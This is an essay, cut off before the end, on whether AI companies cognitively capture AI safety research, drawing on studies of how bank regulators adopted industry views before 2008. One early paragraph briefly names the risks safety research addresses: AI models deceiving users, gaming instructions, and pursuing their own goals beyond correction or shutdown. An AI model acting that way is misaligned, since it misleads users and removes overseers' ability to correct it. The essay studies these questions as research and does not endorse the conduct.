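# Cognitive Capture in AI Safety Research: Do AI Companies Shape What the Field Studies?

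## What is cognitive capture, and why is the question asked of AI safety research?

Cognitive capture is the process by which people who oversee or study an industry adopt its aims and worldview through contact, training and career, without bribery or other corruption. Economists and regulators used the idea to explain why the authorities did so little to restrain banks before the 2008 financial crisis. The same question arises about AI safety research, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because the companies that build the most capable systems also employ, train, equip and help fund many of the people who study the dangers.

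### Regulatory capture

Cognitive capture is a variant of regulatory capture, an older idea that most writers trace to the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Stigler argued, against the view that governments regulate only to correct market failures on the public's behalf, that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The standard examples are occupational licences, which keep newcomers out of a trade, and state limits on the weight of trucks. A few firms with a lot at stake can organise to get the rules they want, while each member of the public loses too little to bother organising. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in the article, though later readers have closely associated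 the two.

Stigler also proposed detecting capture by looking at who gains from a rule and inferring the rule's purpose from that. This method is weak because any regulation moves money from some people to others, so an investigator who looks for winners will always find some. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, make this complaint about several decades of scholarship and offer a stricter definition: an industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it repeatedly directs that regulation away from the public interest and toward its own.

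Anyone who alleges capture must therefore pass two tests. First, they must define the public interest precisely enough for a critic to show them wrong, and then show that policy moved away from it. Carpenter and Moss accept rival ways of measuring the public interest, such as cost-benefit calculation or the settled preferences of democratic majorities, but insist that the accuser pick one and defend it. Second, the accuser must show intent, meaning that the industry knowingly pushed for the change, and that its efforts plausibly account for an appreciable part of the result. Evidence that firms benefited from a rule is not enough, because they may have been lucky or the rule may have benefited everyone.

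Carpenter and Moss accept that this high standard may cause investigators to miss real cases, but they consider false accusations the more common error. Even the example they think comes closest to meeting the standard, the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over which airlines could enter the American market, lacks sufficient proof of what the industry did and intended.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less beneficial, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the regulation. The distinction also applies to research, since a field could lean toward an industry's interests and still produce a great deal of useful work.

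### Capture without corruption

Much of the literature concerns material capture, which works through self-interest in things like campaign money, an agency's budget, or a better-paid job for an official. The hope of a better-paid job depends on the revolving door, the movement of staff between an industry and the bodies that oversee it. Influence can also be non-material. The legal scholar James Kwak, who calls his version of the idea "cultural capture", gave prestige and information as examples in an interview with ProMarket.

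The economist Willem Buiter named the general phenomenon in August 2008, at the annual gathering of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. In *Central banks and financial crises*, Buiter (2008) accused the US Federal Reserve of "cognitive regulatory capture" by Wall Street. He argued that Fed officials, without being bought or blackmailed, had ended up "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the firms they were supposed to supervise.

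Buiter's evidence was a run of decisions that favoured banks when, in his view, better options were available. The Fed had lent $29 billion to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns. It had let borrowers' own clearing banks arrange the valuation of the securities that the borrowers pledged as collateral. It had also cut interest rates by 3.25 percentage points in a year, including 0.75 points at an unscheduled meeting after share prices fell in Europe. Buiter conceded that the inference was difficult. Falling share prices make households poorer and can signal trouble ahead, so a central bank with no special sympathy for Wall Street might also cut rates. The charge therefore depended on judging that the cuts were larger than those effects could justify.

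Tax Justice Network's *Fireworks at Jackson Hole* (2008) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s economics blog, which reported that few participants appeared to support Buiter's view. Their reaction is hard to interpret, because central bankers would reject the accusation if it were mistaken, but also if it were accurate and they shared the outlook it described.

Adair Turner, who became chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) that autumn, described the problem from inside a regulator as "regulatory capture through the intellectual zeitgeist" (Salon, 2009). He was referring to the belief that markets price assets correctly and that more trading in more kinds of asset makes the system safer. Turner told Prospect in 2009 that, because of this belief, the FSA assumed it could not legitimately intervene until it had identified a specific market failure. It did not consider out-of-control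 management sufficient grounds for telling a bank to slow down.

Turner (2016), in *Economics and the Banks*, recalls an example of this habit from October 2008, when he was the new chairman of the FSA. His staff asked him to approve a letter warning the European Commission against a rule that would make lenders keep a share of the loans they packaged and sold to investors. Turner thought the rule was rather a good idea, because lenders had been selling loans whose quality they themselves doubted. The staff replied that it would make these securities harder to trade and so reduce new lending. They did not ask whether more lending was desirable, even though too much lending had caused the crisis they were in.

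Nothing in the story suggests that the staff were corrupt or incompetent. Turner's explanation in *The uses and abuses of economic ideology* (World Finance, 2010) is partly about employment. Finance dominates the job market for economists outside universities, and economists tend not to push hard against ideas that suit it. Regulators also have to recruit from the industry, because that is where people learn how complex products work, and these recruits are "almost bound to share the industry's implicit assumptions". By 2012, similar language was in use at the Bank of England. Jenkins, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, uses the term "cognitive or intellectual" capture in the foreword *Regulators, financial industry and the problem of regulatory capture* (2012) for the mindset in which some supervisors came to regard banks as their "clients".

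Some of this closeness is unavoidable. Pagliari (2012), in *How Can We Mitigate Capture in Financial Regulation?*, describes a paradox in which regulators need constant contact with a fast-changing, technical industry to keep up with it, but this contact exposes them to its influence. Baxter, in *Understanding Regulatory Capture*, suggests that some capture in finance may even be desirable, since the public wants experts as regulators. Baxter also warns that "capture" is an accusation as well as a theory, and that the losing side in a policy dispute will tend to make that accusation even when the outcome was right.

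Carpenter and Moss define capture more narrowly than Buiter does. They apply the same strict tests to non-corrupt capture as to any other kind, so a change in the intellectual climate counts only if it harms the public and firms deliberately set out to cause it. Buiter's osmosis can happen without any such plan. It is simplest to use "cognitive capture" for the process Buiter described, the absorption of an industry's outlook, and to treat harm and deliberate effort as further claims that need separate evidence.

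### Who does AI safety research

AI safety researchers try to prevent several kinds of harm. People may use a model to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A model may behave in ways its developers did not intend, such as by deceiving its users or taking a shortcut that follows an instruction's wording but not its purpose. The most serious worry, and the reason many researchers entered the field, is that future systems more capable than people will pursue their own goals and nobody will be able to correct them or shut them down.

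Four kinds of organisation do most of the work:

- **Frontier companies**, meaning those that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each has its own safety researchers, who can work directly on models that outsiders see late or only in part.
- **Non-profits**, which vary a good deal. METR measures what models can do without human help, Redwood Research designs safeguards that should hold even if a model is untrustworthy, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that companies should stop trying to build superhuman AI.
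- **Universities**, where groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley train many of the field's newcomers.
- **Government institutes**, among them the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models and advises ministers.

People move among all four, and researchers outside the companies often depend on them for access to models. As in Turner's account of finance, the subject is technical, the industry is a leading employer of the relevant experts, and the knowledge is hard to acquire anywhere else. Unlike the FSA, however, most safety researchers have neither legal powers nor a duty to the public.

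### Lab-compatible methods

If company ways of thinking shape the field, the effect should be visible in its research agenda, meaning the problems that researchers treat as worth working on and the methods they accept. Looking for this effect requires sorting research by how well it suits the companies. A *lab-compatible method* is safety research that a frontier company (usually called a "lab" in the field) can carry out or use while it continues to build and sell more capable models. Research by a university team with no company money can also be lab-compatible.

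| Line of research | What researchers do | Fit with a company that goes on building and selling |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer | Usually compatible: the same training makes the product more useful |
| Interpretability | Researchers trace the internal calculations that lead a model to its answer | Usually compatible: it helps a company find faults in models it already has |
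| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Testers check whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network | Usually compatible: the company can add safeguards and release the model |
| Whether to build a system at all | Researchers weigh the expected benefits of a system against its risks before anyone builds it | Usually not: "no" is a possible answer |
| Limits on development | Researchers design caps on the computing power used in training, or ways for countries to verify a pause | Usually not: the limits would restrict the company's main activity |
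| Harms from the business model | Researchers study the effects of racing rivals to release, or of profiting from the time users spend with a chatbot | Usually not: the remedy would cost revenue or market position |

The word "usually" in every row allows for exceptions. Capability testing suits a company well when a bad result leads to an extra filter on the model's answers, but much less when a law or a binding promise turns the same result into an order not to release. A poor fit also doesn't mean that companies never study a subject. A company may well publish a study of how people become emotionally dependent on chatbots, but the findings conflict with its commercial interests if they call for a less engaging product.

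Some work is hard to classify. For example, theoretical research on what it would take for a very capable system to accept correction threatens no product and may offer a company nothing it can use for years. A company can support such work at little cost or ignore it, and either choice is consistent with its business. Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification, may or may not be lab-compatible depending on its use, even when the mathematics is much the same. It is plainly lab-compatible when applied to the security software around a model. But if regulators required a proof that the model itself would never cause serious harm, developers would first have to define "serious harm" in mathematical terms, and the requirement could hold up releases indefinitely.

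Research can be "lab-compatible" without being compromised. Seat belts let carmakers go on selling cars, and they also save lives. If companies are going to build very capable models whatever anyone else says, methods they will adopt may reduce the danger more than proposals they will ignore. Carpenter and Moss argue that when an industry benefits from a regulation, that is no evidence that the public loses by it, and the same is true of research. Research that companies dislike can also be badly done or aimed at the wrong problem.

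### Three questions

The charge of cognitive capture against AI safety research contains three separate claims, and a person could accept one while rejecting the next.

The field is tilted if lab-compatible methods receive a larger share of people, money or attention than some stated baseline would give them. Counts of published research can help show this only after someone has said what the share should be, which requires the same judgment as the public-interest test.

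Researchers might favour these methods because of cognitive capture, meaning that they have absorbed the companies' outlook. They might also favour them because experiments on existing models give quick, clear results, or because they have looked at the alternatives and found them unpromising. The published work could look the same in each case.

Cognitive capture isn't necessarily harmful, because a belief that researchers absorb from AI companies can still be true. It would be harmful if it led the field to neglect work that would have made people safer. Showing this requires identifying the neglected work and explaining why it would have helped.

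## How did bank regulators come to think like the banks?

In the two decades before the 2008 crisis, American regulators repeatedly gave banks what they asked for. The Federal Reserve let them expand into the securities business and declined to enforce consumer protection law against mortgage lenders owned by banking groups. All four main banking agencies reduced the capital banks had to hold against complex securities. Some of these policies had plenty of critics at the time. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervised national banks, proposed to exempt them from more state laws and received over 2,700 comments. The great majority of those that weren't form letters opposed the plan, but the OCC kept the core of it.

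In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's volume, Kwak (2014) tries to explain this record, though he accepts that it may not meet their definition of capture. A crisis doesn't prove that the policies before it were unreasonable when they were adopted. The officials had a respectable argument that lightly regulated markets would make credit cheaper and easier to get, and many of them probably believed it. The question is how so many capable people came to accept a disputed theory that also suited the industry.

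Kwak argues that people judge an argument partly by who makes it. Regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from someone they see as part of their own group (identity), someone they look up to (status), or someone they know (relationships). Kwak imagines an agency employee meeting a lawyer for a Wall Street bank. The two went to the same law school, the lawyer earns several times as much, and their children are at school together. These facts could make the employee more receptive to the lawyer's arguments without any bribe, even though they have no bearing on whether the bank is right.

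### Identity

People favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. In a standard experiment, researchers sort strangers into groups at random, or by a trivial attribute, and ask them to divide money. Participants in one such study, by the economists Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li, gave more to members of their own group, rewarded them more readily and punished them less. The effect also appears in real groups that researchers did not create. Trainee officers in the Swiss army, assigned to platoons at random, trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons.

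A regulator might trust bankers more than consumer advocates because bankers seem more familiar. Kwak also describes a less obvious effect of how regulators see their own job. Someone who sees themselves as a steward of efficient markets will respond to an argument differently from someone who sees themselves as a defender of ordinary people against large companies, even if both want ordinary people to be better off.

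Kwak gives the example of Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees. During the case, the OCC proposed a regulation that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant that Citibank had to follow only the rules of South Dakota, where it had based its credit card business because the state's rules were favourable. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC, and Citibank won. A regulator who saw its job as keeping markets efficient would readily accept that credit costs less when banks don't have to follow fifty sets of state rules.

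Few financial regulators focused on protecting bank customers, because until 2010 no federal agency had that as its main job. Regulators also often became lobbyists. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial agencies registered as lobbyists. Kwak describes a visit by staff from the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to a large financial institution in 2010. An executive who had flown in from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person said, then explained that they worked for the institution's regulator. Regulators station staff permanently inside the largest banks, which helps explain the remark.

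### Status, and the case of the capital rules

The economists Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel gave people a trivia quiz and then announced that some of them were "stars". Participants thought the stars had earned the title with their scores, but the researchers had in effect assigned it at random. Everyone then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. People offered the stars more. Kwak acknowledges that participants may have thought good quiz players deserved more or were more likely to refuse a low offer, but even then, success at trivia would have influenced an unrelated negotiation.

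In other experiments, people also copied those of higher status. Regulators had many reasons to look up to finance in the 2000s. It was rich and glamorous, and at its peak it hired 40% of the Princeton graduates who went straight into work. It also had intellectual prestige, because several winners of the Nobel Prize in economics favoured efficient markets and financial innovation.

Kwak thinks this prestige mattered most where officials could not check the reasoning for themselves, as with capital rules. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners rather than from depositors and lenders, so it takes the first losses. Regulators set a minimum, which banks usually want to be low because borrowing more can increase what they earn on each dollar their owners put in.

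Under Basel I, a 1988 international agreement, the minimum capital a bank had to hold depended on broad categories of loan. A bank typically needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to businesses and $4 for every $100 it lent on ordinary home mortgages, however reliable the borrowers were. This was widely recognized as crude, because not every mortgage is half as risky as a business loan.

Value-at-risk models offered a more precise method. A bank uses past price movements to estimate a threshold that its portfolio losses should rarely exceed. If the one-day value-at-risk is $10 million at the 99% level, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. The estimate reflects the bank's specific holdings, which is an improvement on fixed categories. However, it doesn't show how much more the bank might lose on those days, and it will probably be too low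 if the past data come from calm years.

An official who understood the mathematics could weigh these strengths and weaknesses. One who didn't had to choose between an old rule that was plainly wrong and a new theory that famous economists supported but that had been little tested in practice. Kwak accepts that academic support may be a good sign that a theory is correct. But adopting the new theory also let officials feel sophisticated, which is a poor reason to believe it.

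In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, allowed the major investment banks to calculate their capital with their own internal models, which made it easier for them to borrow more against the same capital. In return the SEC gained new powers to oversee the banks, but it barely used them. Prestige may have contributed to the decision, but the banks also had an obvious financial interest in it and could afford to lobby, so we can't tell from the outcome alone which mattered more.

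### Relationships

People also treat acquaintances better than strangers. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter adds to it, and the recipient decides how much to send back. When college students played, how much they returned depended partly on how closely they were connected to the sender. Familiarity also affects how people respond to being watched. Supermarket cashiers in one study responded to the productivity of the colleague behind them, who could see them working, but not if the two rarely shared a shift.

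Kwak's example from finance is a meeting the US Treasury held for bloggers in November 2009. One of them, Steve Randy Waldman, wrote afterwards that he had felt flattered and grateful, and had left more sympathetic to the officials. He added, "In other words, I have been corrupted, a little." Kwak, who went to a similar meeting the following March, notes that cookies were the only material benefit.

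In principle, consumer groups could influence regulators in the same way banks do, but they rarely have the staff to keep visiting them month after month. While agencies were writing the detailed rules that followed the crisis, Gary Gensler, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, estimated that more than 90% of 475 meetings over five months had probably been with large institutions or corporations.

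Relationships can therefore influence officials who have no wish to work for a bank. For officials who do want a bank job, Kwak suggests that cultural and material capture reinforce each other. Regulators who think banks harm customers will feel uncomfortable siding with banks to help their own careers, but they can avoid the discomfort by coming to believe that free markets are good for customers.

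The experiments show that people have these tendencies, but mostly when the sums of money are small and the stakes are low. We cannot tell from the experiments how strongly the same tendencies affect a regulation that an agency spends a year drafting while lawyers and opponents examine every line.

### Rajan's warning

In 2005, three years before Buiter spoke at the Jackson Hole conference, the economist Raghuram Rajan argued there that financial liberalisation was making the world's financial system less stable. Donald Kohn of the Federal Reserve and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, both strongly criticised his argument, and the Fed did not change its policy.

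Kwak uses the episode to show that academic criticism alone is unlikely to cure cultural capture. It is also evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which prestige is enough to persuade regulators. Rajan was one of the world's leading finance scholars and the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, but he did not persuade the Fed. Perhaps prestige helps an idea when most other respected people already share it, and does much less for a dissenter.

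It is also possible that Kohn and Summers considered the argument on its merits and got it wrong. Economists issue many warnings, and policymakers have to reject most of them.

### When cultural capture is likely, and why it is hard to prove

Kwak lists five conditions that should make cultural capture especially important:

- **Similarity:** regulators and industry representatives have much in common.
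- **Social purpose:** the industry appears to do something good for society, such as helping people buy homes, and regulators can identify with that.
- **Prestige:** the industry has high social, cultural or intellectual status.
- **Social ties:** regulators and industry staff have many personal connections.
- **Technical complexity:** the issues are hard to understand, and it is unclear who would benefit from each option.

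Finance before the crisis met all five. Environmental regulation differs because people often join the US Environmental Protection Agency to protect the environment from industry, and large campaign groups can match some of the industry's presence. Kwak told ProMarket that he thought cultural capture was likely in technology too, since people see the industry as the future and its work is very technical. But he added that technology companies often face powerful opponents, such as the telecoms companies that fought them over the rules for internet traffic.

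People have always been open to influence from friends and from those they admire, so the list does not fully explain the timing. Kwak argues that the influence grew before the crisis because new products raised questions that existing rules did not answer, finance became harder to understand, the industry spent more on lobbying, and the pay gap between banks and agencies widened.

There were other causes in the same years. Academic finance seemed to support free markets, conservative think tanks promoted them, and presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards appointed officials who already wanted less regulation. Kwak concludes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome, and claims only that it probably "lent a helping hand". Kwak repeats the concession in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016): "I completely concede the identification problem."

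Internal documents sometimes show more directly how officials thought. After the crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim of Columbia University to review its supervision of banks. Beim reported that several people there believed supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference" and had therefore looked less aggressively for problems.

Kwak's own example comes from the SEC's case against the investment bank Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment called Abacus. James Kidney, an SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue senior executives, but colleagues opposed him. One of them, Reid Muoio, led the team investigating complex mortgage securities and referred in an email to "good people who have done one bad thing". Kidney had warned colleagues that they might "adopt the thinking of those sponsoring these structures". Kwak reads the email as a sign of sympathy with a whole class of defendants. But he also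 allows that the SEC might have lost the broader case, which would have been a good reason not to bring it.

Kwak told ProMarket that cultural capture had probably declined somewhat since the crisis, as people became more cynical about finance. The theory implies such a decline, since the industry had lost prestige. But officials who had simply weighed the evidence would also have changed their minds, because the crisis was strong evidence against their earlier beliefs.

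### A survey of Dutch supervisors

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, tried to measure part of this process in individual people. They surveyed supervisors at the Dutch central bank, where both worked, and at the Netherlands Authority for the Financial Markets, which oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The 254 people in their analysis had spent an average of 4.9 years in the financial sector before becoming supervisors.

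To measure how strongly supervisors identified with finance, the survey asked them to rate their agreement with six statements from 1 to 7. One was "when I talk about the financial sector, I usually say 'we' rather than 'they'". Another was that criticism of the sector felt like a personal insult. The average score was 3.2, so the typical supervisor leaned towards disagreeing.

Regulators who had worked longer in finance identified with it more, but the correlation was weak (.17). Years in the industry account for about 3% of the variation in identification.

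Veltrop and de Haan then found that supervisors who identified more with finance reported doing their jobs slightly worse, but only after controlling for other factors, including how strongly supervisors identified with their own profession. The standardised coefficient is −0.17 in the results table but 0.18 in the text, although the text also describes the relationship as negative. Without controls, the correlation between identifying with finance and performance is −0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

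Combining the two steps gives an indirect effect of −0.03. If the model is right, a supervisor with about six more years in finance than a colleague would identify more with the industry and, as a result, perform about 0.03 standard deviations worse. An effect of that size would be hard to notice in any one person.

The most useful result may be about professional identity, which the survey measured with statements such as "Being a supervisor is an important part of who I am". The indirect effect of time in finance was −0.07 among supervisors with a weak professional identity, but −0.01 and not statistically significant among those with a strong one. Supervisors who identified strongly with their profession could apparently feel close to the industry without doing their jobs worse.

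The performance measure is a serious weakness. Because the survey was anonymous, Veltrop and de Haan could not obtain ratings from managers, so they asked supervisors to rate themselves as their boss would. These ratings averaged 6.1 out of 7 and had a correlation of only .17 with the formal evaluations that some respondents reported. The statements covered general diligence, such as whether a person "adequately completes assigned duties", but not leniency towards banks. If a whole authority had absorbed the industry's outlook, a captured supervisor might expect a good rating from the boss.

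The survey also took place at a single point in time. Working in finance may lead people to identify with it, but people who already identify with it may stay longer. The survey is weak evidence that identification does not fade after people leave the industry, because Veltrop and de Haan did not follow anyone over time. In the results table, though, supervisors who had served longer identified with finance slightly more.

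### Do people who pass through the revolving door go easier on the industry?

Other researchers have used career and enforcement records to study what officials do. Several found no general sign that people who move between regulators and industry are more lenient.

For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected about 35,000 online CVs of current and former American bank regulators. They reasoned that if officials were going easy on banks in return for jobs, fewer would leave for the private sector when enforcement was strict, but more left at those times. This fits what they call "regulatory schooling", in which banks hire former regulators for their knowledge of the rules. They call the evidence "admittedly naïve", because overall staff flows could conceal favours by individual officials.

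In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), deHaan, Koh and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. Some later joined law firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC, and these lawyers had been tougher while still at the agency. Having a future employer considerably more specialised in this work than the typical one was associated with 28% higher damages, and with a greater chance of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive. Such firms may have hired lawyers for their reputation for toughness.

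Some outcomes were weaker, though, when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or later joined firms with many former SEC staff. In a smaller dataset, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms were neither softer nor tougher than their colleagues. That comparison is the most relevant to cognitive capture because it concerns the outlook people bring with them. However, deHaan and colleagues could study only cases the SEC had decided to bring. Kidney's dispute with his colleagues suggests that sympathy for defendants might matter most earlier, when officials choose whom to charge.

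Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied companies that hired former regulators between 2001 and 2015. The companies became less risky after the hire. The firm-specific part of their share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level in the following quarter. Shive and Forster found little sign that regulators had treated these companies more gently in the two years before or after the hire. They could see only public enforcement, so they conclude that if officials are exchanging favours for jobs, the practice "is not flagrant". Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang also reject capture as an explanation, and argue that officials who move between government and business build a reputation to help them in later private-sector jobs.

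These results count mainly against one form of material capture, the exchange of leniency for a job. Future jobs may still influence regulators in other ways. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) found that unusually many federal employees earn just below the salary at which limits on their later employment begin, which suggests that some hold their pay down to avoid those limits. Toughness can also be self-interested. *The Revolving Door* (Brezis and Cariolle, 2017) argues that officials can gain by writing needlessly complicated rules, because companies will later pay for their knowledge of the loopholes.

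The best evidence that past employment itself weakens oversight comes from accounting. The SEC employs accountants to review companies' financial statements, and most of them used to work for one of the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) examined over 19,000 reviews to see whether reviewers did worse when their former firm had audited the company. Some companies later had to correct their financial statements, which showed that the reviewers had missed or caught a real error. Teams were about 30% less likely to catch these errors when they included someone who used to work for the company's auditor.

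McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* reports a larger gap in the published version of the research. Teams with a connected reviewer flagged errors 16% to 19% of the time, compared with 32% for other teams. Connected reviewers asked fewer questions and pressed companies less persistently to make changes. The effect was strongest in their first three to five years at the SEC.

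This study avoids the main difficulty with Kwak's banking examples. People can reasonably disagree about whether late fees are interest, but a reviewer whose job is to find errors should not miss one because a former employer did the audit. Toynbee stresses in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that the reviewers had no personal or financial stake in the result, but some may have hoped to return to their old firms, so self-interest remains possible. They may also have missed errors because they had learned the same methods as the auditors and found the same things normal, which would be cognitive capture even without loyalty.

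The effect faded with time in the American research, but Veltrop and de Haan found no sign of fading in the Netherlands. The results may not conflict, because the Dutch survey measured feelings towards a whole industry, while the American research measured how people treated the work of one former employer.

Nearly all of these studies compare people within an agency or group of agencies, such as those who came from industry with those who did not. Such comparisons will miss an outlook that has spread to everyone, and Kwak argues that the revolving door also influences officials who never go through it. As a possible example, an article in ProMarket reports that only five of the lawyers identified as working in the SEC's Enforcement Division in 2019 had ever represented shareholders suing companies. Of the lawyers identified there in 2015, none had left to do that work in its traditional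 form.

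## Can a research field be captured in the way a regulator can?

The SEC's accounting reviewers had a defined task, so their failure was clear when a company later corrected an error they had missed. Regulators generally have a legal mandate against which investigators can judge their conduct. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statute as the benchmark, so that capture means special interests have moved policy away from what Congress intended.

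No statute defines what AI safety research must study, so a researcher can spend a whole career on interpretability and never think about limits on development without neglecting a legal duty. Anyone who claims that companies have diverted the field therefore has to say what it would otherwise have studied.

Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, considers this kind of counterfactual hard to establish for regulators, because people can present almost any policy as serving the public. Engstrom adds that non-material capture starts to look like "the marketplace of ideas", in which some ideas win and others lose. This objection is even stronger for research, where ideas are supposed to compete. If interpretability attracts more people than the study of limits on AI development, the reason may be that the arguments for it are better.

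### What should the field be compared with?

One possible baseline is that researchers should work on whatever would reduce expected harm the most. Health research has a rough equivalent in the fair-share principle, which Reiss and Kitcher (2009) use to argue for reform. Under this principle, a disease that causes 10% of the world's suffering from disease should get 10% of the research resources.

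This is hard to apply to AI because there are no records of the suffering caused by catastrophes that have not happened. Even with good estimates of the harm, a grave danger might deserve little research if research could do little about it.

We also have to assign harm to a cause. *On the unfairness of the fair-share principle for health research* (2025) objects that estimates of disease burden count only the immediate causes of ill health and ignore the social conditions behind them. The same problem would arise with AI. Suppose a company cuts its testing short to keep up with a rival, and criminals use the resulting model to break into a hospital's network. Counting this as a failure of safeguards would support lab-compatible research, while counting it as a result of competition between companies would support research that companies have less reason to welcome.

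Another baseline is what disinterested experts would choose. In a survey of machine learning experts described in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), 70% said that safety research should have more or much more priority. When the examples of safety research included more everyday problems, such as biased decisions, the combined share stayed the same but fewer people chose "much more". These answers are about how much safety research there should be, so they give little evidence of which kinds experts would choose.

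It may also be hard to find experts who are both disinterested and well informed. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked at 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They counted an author as tied to industry if the author had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Authors with six or more of these papers almost always had such a tie, so a panel of leading experts without ties would have been very small. Experts without ties aren't necessarily neutral either, since some avoided companies because they already distrusted them.

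The last candidate benchmark is what the public would want. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" when it pursues the goals that well-informed people would endorse after a democratic discussion in which they took each other's needs seriously. Larroulet Philippi, in *Well-Ordered Science*, replies that nobody can know what this imaginary discussion would conclude, so it cannot serve as a benchmark. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that we have no reason to adopt the ideal.

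A poll of real people would produce an answer, but companies may have influenced what those people think. In *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, Li (2023) studied how rules on digital trade got into international agreements. Lobbyists had helped shape the idea of the public interest that officials then adopted, so the result looked like a consensus. If people learn about AI risk mainly from AI companies, those companies could shape their priorities in the same way.

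A more modest approach is to compare researchers with company ties to those without. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted papers from both groups into five topics. Overall, 49% of the papers had industry ties, and the share was similar in three of the topics. Ties were more common in research on how misinformation spreads, which often tested why people share false headlines, and less common in research on platform dynamics. We would expect this pattern if companies steered attention from their products towards their users, but the study cannot show that they did.

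The comparison does not require a definition of the ideal mix of research. But it cannot show which group has the better priorities, and it would not detect an outlook that both groups share.

### Zingales on economists

Economists, like AI safety researchers, have no statute to follow, which makes them a closer precedent than bank regulators. *Preventing Economists' Capture* (Zingales, 2014), another chapter in Carpenter and Moss's volume, argues that economists who think ordinary incentives lead regulators to favour an industry should expect the same of themselves. Economists need data that companies hold, and many would like consulting work or a seat on a board. Even those who care only about reputation want people in business to take them seriously.

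A company can use access to its data to influence research without making any improper request. After a colleague of Zingales wrote a favourable paper about payday loans, a payday lender offered her the chance to run a study with it. The company had no say over her conclusions, but if she had found and emphasised something embarrassing, she would probably have lost the chance to work with payday lenders again. Zingales later told The Politic that Uber had won over economists by giving data only to people studying aspects of the company that it wanted to promote.

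To look for bias in publication, Zingales took the 150 most downloaded papers on executive pay from an online research archive, dropped a few surveys, and classified the remaining 144 by their abstracts. About 15% defended the level of pay or said it should be higher, and 21% said it was too high. Papers in the leading economics journals were more favourable to executives. This result is fragile because, by Zingales's figures, it rests on only about three papers, two of which defended pay levels.

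The evidence on citations is somewhat stronger. Papers that defended pay levels received about 78 more citations than other papers with the same number of downloads. The average paper had 83 citations. But downloads are a rough measure of quality, so the papers that defended pay may just have been better.

Authors' employers seemed to matter too. Among papers with at least one author at a business school, 19% defended pay levels and 16% criticised them, compared with 8% and 28% among the rest. Much of the gap in criticism came from the prolific law professor Lucian Bebchuk. Once Zingales accounted for Bebchuk's papers, that gap was no longer statistically significant, though a weaker difference in support for pay levels remained.

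Zingales also used a regular survey of leading economists. Those who had served on a corporate board were four times as likely to disagree that the typical chief executive is overpaid. They were no more confident in their answers than the others, which Zingales takes as a sign that they did not have better information. But boards may prefer to appoint economists who already think executives earn their pay.

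Zingales doesn't claim that capture is complete. The theory that markets are efficient was unwelcome to much of the finance industry, because it implies that paying experts to pick shares is usually a waste of money. It became influential anyway. Zingales notes that this happened around the time a centre at the University of Chicago made share price data available to all researchers, who didn't need a bank's permission to study the subject.

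Zingales offers a thought experiment about two ways to deal with banks that are too big to fail. One would solve the problem at great cost to the banks, and the other would solve part of it cheaply. An economist who wants only fame should support the cheap one, because conference organisers and journal referees will think it more realistic. Lab-compatible methods in AI safety may benefit from a similar judgement. That judgement could be correct, since a complete solution doesn't help if nobody adopts it.

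### How funding can shift a field without corrupting anyone

The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner used a computer model of a scientific community to study a related process in "Experimentation by Industrial Selection" (2017). They started from a real case in which some medical researchers believed that drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks, while others doubted it. Both groups did honest work, but drug companies could choose to fund the researchers who were more likely to produce something they could sell. Thousands of patients died before the drugs' dangers became clear.

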